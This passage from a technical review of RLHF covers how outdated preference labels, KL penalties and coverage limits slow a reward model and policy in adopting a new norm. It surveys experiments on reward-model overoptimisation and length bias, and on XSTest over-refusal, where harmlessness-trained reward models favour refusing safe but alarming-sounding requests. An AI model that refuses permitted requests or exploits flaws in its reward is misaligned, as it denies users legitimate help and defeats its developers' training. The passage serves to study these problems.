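The reward model fits this with a score margin of ln(0.69/0.31), or about +0.80 in favour of the refusal. Under the new norm alone, the margin would be ln(0.20/0.80), or about −1.39. So although the developer has changed its instructions and collected thousands of correct labels, the reward model still rewards the policy for refusing.

| New labels as a share of the data | Labels favouring the refusal | Fitted margin for the refusal |
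|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | +2.20 |
| 30% | 69% | +0.80 |
| 57% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 27% | −0.99 |
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 |

The reward model favours partial compliance only when new labels make up more than 57% of the data. A simple majority is not enough because the old annotators agreed more than the new ones. The old annotators chose the refusal nine times in ten, while the new annotators reject it eight times in ten. Even with 90% new labels, the margin is well below what the new norm requires.

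This takes even longer when the relevant comparisons are rare. The 10,000 old pairs in the earlier example include about 360 that compare a refusal with partial compliance. To outweigh them, a developer needs more than 480 new labels on pairs of the same type. If the developer still samples from the old policy, getting that many would take over 13,000 new pairs.

The developer can also give each old label a weight below one. With the 70/30 mixture, a weight below about 0.32 reverses the sign of the margin. At a weight of 0.1, the margin is about −0.70, half of what it should be. Dropping the old labels entirely would remove the error, but doing so across the whole dataset would also discard labels on other requests that are still correct. Several research groups have tested algorithms that discount old labels.

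A single weight for all old labels doesn't distinguish those that agree with the new norm from those that don't. If the method of Ackermann and colleagues were extended to a change of norm, each old label for the refusal would get a weight of 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, and each old label for partial compliance would get a weight of 0.80/0.10, or 8. These weights would exactly reproduce the new preference, but the developer would have to know that preference to calculate them, and the result would depend heavily on the few old labels for partial compliance.

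Annotators with one stable standard and fairly divided opinions could also produce the 69%. If the developer has kept the date of each label or the version of the instructions, it can estimate the 90% and the 20% separately. Without either, a pairwise preference model does no better than a scalar one, because its best estimate from the mixed data is also 69%.

### Why the policy lags behind the new norm

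Even a reward model that has fully learned the new norm may not change the policy much. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the strength of the KL penalty as β, which has the same role as τ in the earlier formula. For a single prompt, with π₀ as the starting model, the policy must solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

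*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for maximising something under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Rearranging, log π(y) equals log π₀(y) plus r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials and making the probabilities sum to one gives the optimum stated earlier, now with the rescaling written out:

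$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), π\* is the only optimum, because every other policy's value is below the maximum by exactly β times that policy's KL divergence from π\*.

For a third illustration, let β be 1, and let partial compliance have a reward 2 points higher than either a refusal or a full answer. The formula then gives these shares:

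| Response | Starting share | Multiplier | Product | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 1 | 0.900 | 80% |
| Partial compliance | 2% | 7.39 | 0.148 | 13% |
| Full answer | 8% | 1 | 0.080 | 7% |

A 2-point advantage means that annotators prefer partial compliance to either alternative about 88% of the time. Although the reward model has learned this correctly and training has found the exact optimum, the policy still refuses four requests out of five. For partial compliance to make up half of all responses, its advantage would have to be about 3.9 points, meaning that annotators prefer it 98% of the time.

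The result depends heavily on β. Halving it to 0.5 raises partial compliance to 53%, and at 0.1 nearly every response would be partially compliant. A developer can overcome the inertia by weakening the penalty, but this gives up some of the protection the penalty provides against over-optimisation. The formula describes the end point of training, so a developer who stops early may see less change.

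Mixed labels and inertia can together make a response rarer just after the developer has decided to encourage it. If refusals have the +0.80 margin over partial compliance from the 70/30 mixture, and full answers score the same as refusals, training at a β of 1 would reduce partial compliance from 2% to 0.9%.

Repeated rounds can help if the developer uses each round's policy as the starting model for the next. With the same 2-point advantage, partial compliance would rise from 2% to 13%, then 53%, then 89%. If the developer always measures the penalty against the original model, repeating the training with the same reward brings no further gain.

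*SAGE* (2026) describes the same effect in training with rewards that a program can check. A rare response that earns a reward gains probability only in proportion to its starting probability, so training tends to neglect rare but valid solutions. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves the limiting case: if the starting model never succeeds at a task, the optimal policy never does either. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models give every possible response a nonzero probability, so this case does not strictly arise. But at β = 1, a response with a starting probability of one in a million would need a reward advantage of almost 14 points to make up half of the output.

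These effects also occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to train the policy directly on comparisons, a method known as DPO. In DPO, a response's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy, plus a constant that cancels when two responses are compared. If annotators choose partial compliance over a refusal 80% of the time and β is 1, the DPO optimum multiplies the ratio of partial compliance to refusals by four. That ratio starts at 2 to 90, so the policy would still refuse about 11 times as often as it partly complied. Outdated labels affect the policy through the same calculation.

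### What old data can guarantee

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that a change in the data is a more serious problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes recover the policy if the reward model is still sound. Theorists have since worked out how much a reward model's error on old data can mislead a new policy.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, compare the value a policy appears to have according to the reward model, J_model, with its value under the true reward, J_true. Their bound is

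$$|J_{\text{model}}-J_{\text{true}}|\;\le\; C\,\sqrt{L},\qquad C=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{old}}(x,y)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

Here L is the reward model's average squared error on the old data, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The coverage coefficient C measures how poorly the old data represents the prompts the new policy will receive and the responses it will produce. It equals 1 if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy produces more of the responses that were rare in the old data.

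Suppose the reward model's typical error, √L, is 0.1. For the policy in the third illustration, which partly complies 13% of the time, C is about 1.28, so the reward model's estimate of the policy's average reward can be off by at most 0.13. For a policy that always partly complies, C is √50, or about 7.1, and the bound rises to 0.71, which is very loose on a scale from 0 to 1.

The larger bound allows for the worst case, in which all of the reward model's error falls on the responses the new norm favours. Those are the partially compliant responses, which made up just 2% of the old data. A reward model could be wrong by 0.71 on every one of them, score every refusal and full answer perfectly, and still have a typical error of only 0.1 on that data. The KL penalty keeps C small by keeping the policy close to its old behaviour, which limits the damage from reward errors but also limits how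 far the policy can move towards the new norm.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of one coefficient for prompts and another for responses, so a developer can estimate separately whether it needs new prompts or new responses. If questions about pool chemicals made up 5% of the labelled prompts but 30% of users' prompts, the coefficient for prompts would be about 1.5. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), an early empirical comparison, found that reward models were more sensitive to changes in responses than to changes in prompts.

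The bound requires that every prompt and response that can occur under the new policy had some chance of appearing in the old data, that C is finite, and that the error on old data is bounded. That error is measured against the true reward, so a developer cannot calculate it directly from comparisons. The theorem also assumes a single, unchanging true reward, so as stated it covers prompt shift and response shift but not concept shift.

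It can still say something about a changed norm if the new norm's reward takes the place of the true reward. By the triangle inequality, the reward model's error then splits into two parts:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[(\hat r-r_{\text{new}})^2]}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[(\hat r-r_{\text{old}})^2]}\;+\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[(r_{\text{old}}-r_{\text{new}})^2]}$$

The first part measures the reward model's error in learning the old norm, and the second measures how far apart the two norms are. More labels under the old instructions can reduce only the first. Both parts are multiplied by C, so the guarantee is weakest when a change of norm also moves the policy towards rare responses.

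Ackermann and colleagues also prove a bound for their reweighted reward model. It shrinks as the dataset grows, provided the loss and weights are bounded, but it is proportional to the largest weight. If a policy goes from partly complying 2% of the time to 50%, an old pair of partly compliant responses gets a weight of 25 × 25, or 625. Reweighting old pairs therefore becomes less dependable as the policy moves further from the old one.

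Other researchers bound regret, which is how far a learned policy falls short of the best one. For a policy that always gives the same response to a given prompt, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) defines the coverage coefficient as the average over prompts of 1 divided by that response's probability in the old data. Under the old norm, the best response was a refusal, with a coefficient of 1/0.90, or 1.1. Under the new norm, the best response is partial compliance, with a coefficient of 1/0.02, or 50. The dataset is therefore about 45 times worse by this measure under the new norm, although its prompts and responses are unchanged.

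How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the estimated rewards. A greedy policy chooses the response with the highest estimate, and its regret bound depends on coverage across many possible policies, since overestimating any response can lead it to choose badly. A pessimistic policy first lowers the estimates that rest on little data, and its bound depends only on coverage of the best policy. *Pointwise or Pairwise* notes that pessimism is harder to implement, because the developer must know the probabilities under the old policy and have a useful limit on how badly the reward model can fit. After a change of norm, a pessimistic policy would also tend to avoid the rare responses that the new norm favours, because they have the least data.

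*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) studies a simplified problem with a fixed list of prompts and responses. Its upper bounds on the shortfall depend on the ratio of the coverage coefficient to the number of samples, or on the square root of that ratio. Either way, if coverage is 45 times worse, the same guarantee requires 45 times as much data.

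A better algorithm cannot remove this dependence on coverage in general. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of every method that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons sampled from the starting policy. The bound depends on coverage, but it describes the worst case, so a particular dataset may be easier to learn from. If a different model wrote the responses, that model's coverage matters instead. In the cleaning-products example, sampling from a model that partly complies 20% of the time would lower the coefficient for the new norm from 50 to 5.

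## Experiments with new responses and an unchanged standard

Most experiments on outdated reward models keep the norm fixed and change only the responses. They measure how much of the problem would remain if everyone agreed on what a good response was and never changed their minds. Many replace human annotators with a large "gold" reward model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did. The gold model's scoring doesn't change, so a label from the first round of training is as valid as one from the last. If a smaller reward model is fitted to those labels and its scores later diverge from the gold model's, the cause must be unfamiliar text, too little data or the smaller model's limited capacity.

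### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the RLHF loop four times in a row. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters on these labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They ran nearly every version of the experiment eight times.

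A developer running this loop has to decide in every round which comparisons to use, which reward to optimise and where the policy should start. Wolf and colleagues compared several options for each decision:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | The newest round only; all rounds together; equal samples from every round, with the total size held constant |
| Reward to optimise | The newest reward model; the average of all the models' scores; the lowest of their scores; a single model with averaged parameters |
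| Starting point for the policy | The original model; the previous round's policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and finished policies |

Every way of handling the comparisons beat a single round of training. After one round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the original model passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds the score was still positive at that divergence. Training the reward model on all the comparisons together worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats.

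The combined dataset's advantage probably comes from its size. By the fourth round, it held about 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options each used 1,000. Equal samples from every round did only slightly better than the newest 1,000 comparisons, so older responses add little when the total is fixed. Anthropic had used the option that did best here, adding each week's comparisons to the old ones.

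Combining several reward models brought no significant gain over using the newest one, at least with the smaller models. With 160-million-parameter models, using the reward models' average or lowest score came close to the result for combined data by the fourth round.

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original model every round was the most reliable choice, although it limits how far the policy can develop. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. A better reward model could not repair such a policy once it had over-optimised, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blended policies improved steadily, but blending could not recover the runs that had over-optimised most.

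Gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version after four. Wolf and colleagues discuss whether the loop could settle at a stable point, where retraining the reward model on the new policy's responses would leave it unchanged. They see no guarantee of steady progress towards such a point, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy.

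### Reward models on unfamiliar text

A developer that skips some rounds of labelling has to rely on a reward model to score text that was not in the model's training data. Some developers label new responses with the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this implied reward generalises to new data as well as a separate reward model does.

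For a prompt shift, they trained both kinds of reward on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, which the same annotators had judged. For a response shift, they kept the prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3 write new responses. GPT-4, which had labelled the original dataset, judged the new pairs under the same protocol. DPO's implied reward was less accurate than the separate reward model under both shifts.

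Lin and colleagues also trained on one of three datasets and tested on five others. On new examples from the training dataset, the two kinds of reward did about equally well, with the separate reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90%. These are the results for models trained on Anthropic's comparisons from 2022:

| Base model | Kind of reward | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on other datasets |
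|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Separate reward model | 70.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2B | Implied by DPO | 70.8% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 7B | Separate reward model | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 7B | Implied by DPO | 75.3% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Separate reward model | 72.3% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Implied by DPO | 70.7% | 63.2% |

Across all the shifts, the implied reward was about three percentage points less accurate on average and seven at worst. But it was about one point more accurate when the researchers trained Gemma 2B on one set of chatbot conversations and tested it on two similar datasets.

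The tests on other datasets did not hold the standard fixed. People labelled some of the datasets and GPT-4 labelled others, and the criteria for a good summary differ from those for a good chat reply. Both kinds of reward may therefore have lost some accuracy because the standards differed. The news summaries and the new Llama responses give cleaner evidence because the annotators stayed the same.

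The less accurate reward also produced a weaker policy. In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues continued DPO for two rounds, labeling the new responses with either the separate reward model or the implied reward. The starting policy had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. This rose to 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implied reward.

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, report a much worse failure. Their team at SaluteDevices trained a reward model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models, then asked human assessors to judge pairs of responses from the company's own model. The reward model agreed with the assessors on 56% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

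Length was part of the problem. In the team's preference data, the better response was usually the longer one, so they balanced the data before training another reward model. On pairs of summaries where the shorter one was better, it was right 59% of the time for other models' responses but only 34% of the time for their own model's. For translations, the figures were 78% and 37%. Accuracy well below 50% means the reward model systematically chose the longer response. On the other models' responses, which were more familiar, it could apparently also use other signs of quality.

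Unfamiliar responses may not be the only cause of the 56% figure. When the team tried GPT-4 as an annotator, its choices matched the assessors' only about half the time, so the assessors' judgments may have been hard for any model to predict. The assessors may also have applied a different standard from the one used to label the training data.

Kutalev and Markoff tried several datasets for training their policy with DPO. Training on about 200,000 comparisons of other models' responses produced a policy that beat the original 57 to 43 but got worse at some types of task. They then filtered a larger collection by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They kept a pair only if both responses had about the same perplexity under their own model as that model's output. Training on the remaining 380,000 pairs produced a policy that won 64 to 36, with slight losses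 on two of ten types of task.

A third dataset contained only 11,000 pairs, all written by the company's own model. Training on it also produced a 64 to 36 win, with no losses on any type of task. This supports the view that on-policy data is far more useful per comparison, but the labels were also better, because the team kept only pairs on which three assessors agreed.

### Refreshing a reward model without new labels

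Labelling new responses in every round is slow and expensive, so several groups have tried to update the reward model using the original labels and the current policy's unlabelled output. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, first train a reward model and a policy with ordinary RLHF. They then collect responses from that policy, use them to help retrain the reward model, and train a new policy from the original starting model.

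They tested two ways of using the unlabelled responses. One treats two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same thing, and trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what they share and discard superficial differences. The other invents new comparisons:

1. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt.
2. An algorithm groups responses that mean the same thing.
3. If the largest group makes up a big enough share of the ten, the response in it with the highest reward becomes the preferred one.
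4. A random response from the other groups becomes the rejected one.

The reasoning is that a model's most consistent answer is usually its best. Lang and colleagues compared each policy with an older OpenAI model, and the table shows how often the policy won.

| Test | Ordinary RLHF | Shared representation | Invented comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, simulated judges | 46.8% | 49.1% | 50.2% |
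| AlpacaFarm, human judges | 55.1% | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| LLMBar | 47.5% | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| Vicuna | 57.5% | 61.3% | 62.5% |

The gains all point the same way but are small. AlpacaFarm has 805 prompts, so chance could explain a difference of two points between human win rates. Vicuna has only 80, so its five-point gain amounts to four prompts.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, propose a method called MetaRM. They noticed that as a policy changes, the reward model gives its various responses to a prompt increasingly similar scores, which leaves training with little to go on. MetaRM restores the differences in four steps:

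1. Sample k responses s₁, …, s_k to the same prompt from the current policy, and measure how far apart the reward model's scores are:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\theta(s_i)-r_\theta(s_j)|\big)$$

2. Adjust the reward model's parameters θ temporarily in the direction that increases J: $\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$.
3. Use the adjusted parameters to calculate the usual loss L on the original labelled pairs.
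4. Apply the resulting correction to the parameters from before the adjustment: $\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta')$.

Here σ is the logistic function, and η and α set the size of each step. In effect, the reward model learns more from the original pairs that also help it tell the new responses apart. *MetaRM* (2024), a separate paper on the method, also presents it as a way to handle unfamiliar data without further labels.

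Wang and colleagues repeated the process for several rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 judged how often each round's policy beat the original:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 39% | 62% | 73% | 67% | not reported |
| Harmless dialogue | 44% | 65% | 69% | 64% | not reported |
| Summaries | 51% | 55% | 67% | 78% | 72% |

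Many of the remaining comparisons in dialogue were ties, and human judges gave similar results. Performance peaked in the third round for dialogue and the fourth for summaries. The reward in dialogue training kept rising in the fourth round, after performance had peaked, and the researchers suspected it was no longer entirely reliable. The best round also beat ordinary RLHF, winning 65% of comparisons on helpful dialogue and losing 5%. The researchers picked that round after seeing the results, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

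More recently, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses throughout training, and reports faster progress and better results on new prompts.

The off-policy correction that Ackermann and colleagues derived also performed well in experiments. They trained a policy on 100,000 samples and then retrained the reward model on the reweighted old comparisons. They continued training with the new reward model, using a KL penalty that measured distance from the current policy instead of the original one. A gold model both labelled the data and judged the results. On a summarisation task, ordinary RLHF beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time and the corrected version 73.6%, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model, the figures were 57.0% and 70.4%.

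Reweighting may account for only a small part of the improvement. In a single-run comparison, ordinary RLHF scored 59.6%, and moving the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5% with the old reward model. Adding one reweighted reward model gave 68.6%, and adding a second gave 71.7%. The weights were also much closer to equal than the theory prescribes. To stop a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 625 into about 1.006.

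They also wrote and tested their own implementation of Lang and colleagues' method, which uses invented comparisons. The method beat ordinary RLHF in one of four settings and lost by five to eight points in the other three. It had less training than ordinary RLHF in the two summarisation settings, so the test was not quite even, but the results cast doubt on the small gains in the original study.

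### Old judgments on new responses

When the same gold model supplies the labels and judges the results, an experiment cannot show whether that model's standard is out of date. A method that applied an obsolete norm perfectly to every new response would get a perfect score. None of these experiments changed the norm partway through, but their procedures are explicit enough to work out what each would do if it had changed.

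In the earlier cleaning-products example, the policy refuses 90% of requests and partly complies with 2%. Suppose that all the labels predate the norm favouring partial compliance, and that the developer invents comparisons from ten responses per prompt. All ten will be refusals about 35% of the time, leaving nothing to compare. For nearly all the other prompts, refusals will be the largest group, so the preferred response will be a refusal. About 13% of prompts will produce a comparison where a refusal beats partial compliance, whereas only 3.6% of the original pairs compared the two at all. The invented data would therefore add many more judgments on this question, nearly all of them wrong under the new norm.

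MetaRM's measure J rises when the scores of a refusal and a partially compliant response move apart, whichever is higher. Only the original labels determine which response should score higher, so the reward model would learn to separate the two scores more sharply but still rank the refusal first.

Off-policy correction reweights old comparisons but keeps their original preference labels. Once the policy begins to comply partly, comparisons involving partial compliance gain weight. Their labels are outdated because the new norm favours partial compliance, so the better the correction works, the more closely the retrained reward model fits the old standard on these responses.

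Cleaning the labels could cause further harm. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and found that for about a quarter of pairs, the models' average score was higher for the response the annotator had rejected. Reversing the labels on the most suspicious fifth of the data improved accuracy. GPT-4's choice matched the original label on only 16% of the 500 most suspicious test pairs, so many of those labels probably were mistakes. But in the earlier mixture of 70% old and 30% new labels, the reward models' predictions would follow the old norm, and about three quarters of the labels they contradicted would come from annotators correctly applying the new one.

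Filtering by perplexity has a similar weakness. If the current policy rarely produces the kind of response now wanted, it may assign high perplexity to good examples, and the filter would remove them.

A change of norm would also change the ranking of the three options in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. If the norm changed just before the fourth round, three quarters of the labels in the combined dataset would follow the old norm. With the preferences from the earlier mixed-label example, about 73% of the combined labels comparing a refusal with partial compliance would favour the refusal. Equal samples from every round would give the same figure. Using only the newest comparisons did worst when the standard was fixed, but after this change it would be the only option that taught the reward model the new preference.

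Where the standard has not changed, as with requests to write a poem or fix a program, old judgments still apply to new responses, so a developer can carry them over and collect new labels only on subjects where the norm has changed. If it is unclear which subjects those are, current annotators can judge a sample of the latest policy's responses on each subject. A refreshed reward model should agree with these annotators more often than the old one did if only the responses have changed. If the norm has changed too, agreement may stay the same or even fall.

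## Experiments with a changed standard

Experiments that change the standard usually change something else too. The easiest method is to compare two existing datasets, but their annotators judged different requests as well as following different rules. Researchers can isolate the standard by relabelling the same prompts and responses, and so far they have mostly used a program to do this.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

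Anthropic's 2022 data contains comparisons made under two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of these comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data could not explain any differences between the models.

Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below 50% on the other kind, so their training had made them less accurate than random guessing.

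Including some of each kind fixed most of this. In the larger models, average accuracy across the two kinds rose steeply once the mixture contained both, then stayed fairly flat. Smaller models had a clearer peak near the middle, so the exact proportions mattered more for them.

Anthropic also kept the data the same and changed only how much the harmlessness comparisons counted:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{helpfulness}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

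Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed reward model may first classify the conversation and then score the response by the matching standard. Larger models may do this better because they are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. It measured how far new conversations lay from the helpfulness data in a model's internal representation. In the best case, a red-teaming conversation lay further away than a helpfulness conversation about 85% of the time. With ten harmful prompts as examples, a detector built on the 52-billion-parameter model ranked the two kinds correctly 94% of the time, compared with 86% for one built on the 13-million-parameter model.

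If the explanation is right, a reward model can learn two conflicting standards as long as the request shows which one applies. When a norm changes, the request no longer shows this, so even a very large model can only fit the mixture of old and new labels.

The conflict seems to come from opposed judgments and not just from training one model on two tasks. When Anthropic combined its comparisons with judgments of text summaries, large reward models did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone.

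### What each standard teaches

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, which researchers still use widely. They started with three sizes each of two families of small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and trained each model on helpfulness data alone, harmlessness data alone, and both together. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced 54 reward models.

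They tested these models on XSTest, among other benchmarks. XSTest measures over-refusal, and the version they used has 154 requests that call for a refusal and 250 that contain alarming words but deserve an answer. This table shows how often each kind of reward model gave the higher score to the right response:

| Training data | Refusing was right | Answering was right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
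| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

The harmlessness-only models scored a refusal above an answer almost regardless of the request. Training a policy with them would push it to refuse nearly every safe question that sounds dangerous. The helpfulness-only models had the opposite bias. If the two halves of the test count equally, each of these two kinds of model averaged a little over 50%, while models trained on both kinds of data averaged 75%. So only the models trained on both had learned much about which requests to answer, and even they favoured refusal on more than a third of the safe ones.

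Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise what mixed training loses. They define retention as the share of test items that the mixed model gets right, among those that at least one of the single-standard models gets right:

$$\text{Retention}=\frac{|C_{\text{mixed}}\cap(C_{\text{helpful}}\cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{helpful}}\cup C_{\text{harmless}}|}$$

Each C is the set of items that one model gets right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. It ranged from 0.24 on a set designed to reward careful reading of the instruction to 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions.

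These averages look worse than they are, because a mixed model can score low on retention without having forgotten anything. If one reward model always favours answers and another always favours refusals, at least one of them will be right on nearly every item, so retention will be almost the same as the mixed model's ordinary accuracy. On XSTest, for example, retention was 0.68 and accuracy 64% for safe requests, and 0.86 and 86% for unsafe ones.

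The harmlessness-only models did surprisingly well on one adversarial set from LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can identify the response that follows the instruction when the alternative merely looks good. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 23% for the helpfulness-only models and 21% for the mixed ones. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive responses. But the same models were right only 18% of the time on an easy set of ordinary instructions. They may simply give higher scores to responses that look less helpful, which is correct only on tests where the response that looks more helpful is the wrong one.

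The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero, even on pairs they ranked correctly. This is a more practical problem, because under the same KL penalty, a smaller score difference changes the policy less. A developer whose reward model ranks responses correctly under both standards might still need to weaken the penalty to see a change in the policy's behaviour.

To find where the conflict arises, Tanwar and Atanasova examined the models' neurons, the internal units whose activity varies as a model processes text. For each single-standard model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activity on that model's own kind of data. About 50% of the neurons in the combined helpfulness and harmlessness sets appeared in both sets, compared with about 30% for random selections.

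They then switched off groups of neurons in the mixed models. Switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered it by about one point at most. The shared group should be about twice as large as either of the others, based on the overlap figure, but that is not enough to explain the difference in accuracy loss.

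In a final test, they copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-standard model into the mixed one. They scored a task +1 if the two copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. Harmlessness tasks averaged −0.50, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, which suggests that the two standards use the same neurons in incompatible ways. This evidence is limited because there were only eight harmlessness tasks. The 17 helpfulness tasks averaged −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

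### Whether larger models escape the conflict

Anthropic's results suggest that the conflict fades as reward models grow. Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones, and Tanwar and Atanasova's largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Anthropic's largest.

Their own results partly support Anthropic's position. The table below covers the mixed SmolLM2 models. The shortfall is how far the mixed model's accuracy on held-out comparisons falls below the average accuracy of the two single-standard models, each tested on its own kind of data.

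| Parameters | Shortfall | XSTest, refusing was right | XSTest, answering was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 6.0 points | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| 360 million | 4.0 points | 89.6% | 67.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.0 point | 98.1% | 68.1% |

On held-out comparisons, the conflict had almost disappeared at 1.7 billion parameters, which is still small for a model. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, with shortfalls of 4.8 points for the small version, 3.5 for the medium and 5.9 for the large, although the large version's accuracy varied a lot between random seeds. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its age may matter as much as its size.

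On XSTest, by contrast, the larger SmolLM2 models were much better than the smaller ones at favouring refusals of unsafe requests, but hardly any better at favouring answers to safe ones. The largest still scored the refusal higher on nearly a third of safe requests, while a helpfulness-only model of the same size did so on fewer than 5%.

A likely reason is that Anthropic's held-out comparisons resemble its training data, where alarming words usually come from a red-teamer. A larger model can learn this association more reliably and apply the harmlessness standard whenever such words appear. XSTest's safe requests deliberately use alarming words in harmless questions. If this is right, the remaining over-refusal comes from a gap in the data, and a developer would need to add comparisons in which answering such a question is preferred to refusing.

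Anthropic gave every mixture the same number of comparisons, whereas Tanwar and Atanasova trained their mixed models on the full dataset and the others on only part of it. Their mixed models fell short despite having more data.

Researchers could help settle the question by training one modern model family at sizes from 100 million to tens of billions of parameters, with equal amounts of data for each standard and for the mixture. If the mixed models caught up on both held-out comparisons and safe requests that sound alarming, Anthropic's explanation would be enough. If they caught up only on held-out comparisons, the researchers could add the missing kind of comparison at one size and see whether the over-refusal disappeared.

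### Good labels from a different dataset

A developer that has just adopted a new norm will have few judgments made under it. One proposed remedy is to train a small model on those judgments and have it label more data for a larger model. This is called weak-to-strong training, because a weaker model teaches a stronger one. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested how well the resulting reward models cope with data collected under different rules:

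1. They divided a preference dataset in half and trained a small reward model on the original labels of one half.
2. The small model labelled the other half.
3. They trained a larger reward model, the student, on those new labels.
4. They tested both models on the same dataset and on two others about the same broad quality.

The experiments used Anthropic's data, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback for helpfulness, and Anthropic's data, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL for harmlessness. The teacher models had one to two billion parameters and the student models had eight billion. All of them came from the Llama and Qwen families.

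Students often outperformed their teachers on the dataset they were trained on, but not on other datasets. Training Llama on Anthropic's harmlessness data with the simplest version of the method raised its accuracy on that data from 70.0% to 73.1%, but the student and its teacher both scored 88.5% on RAIL. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback gained 1.7 points on that dataset and 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one Qwen experiment, a student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with a variant that encourages confident predictions gained 1.2 points on that dataset and lost 0.4 on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

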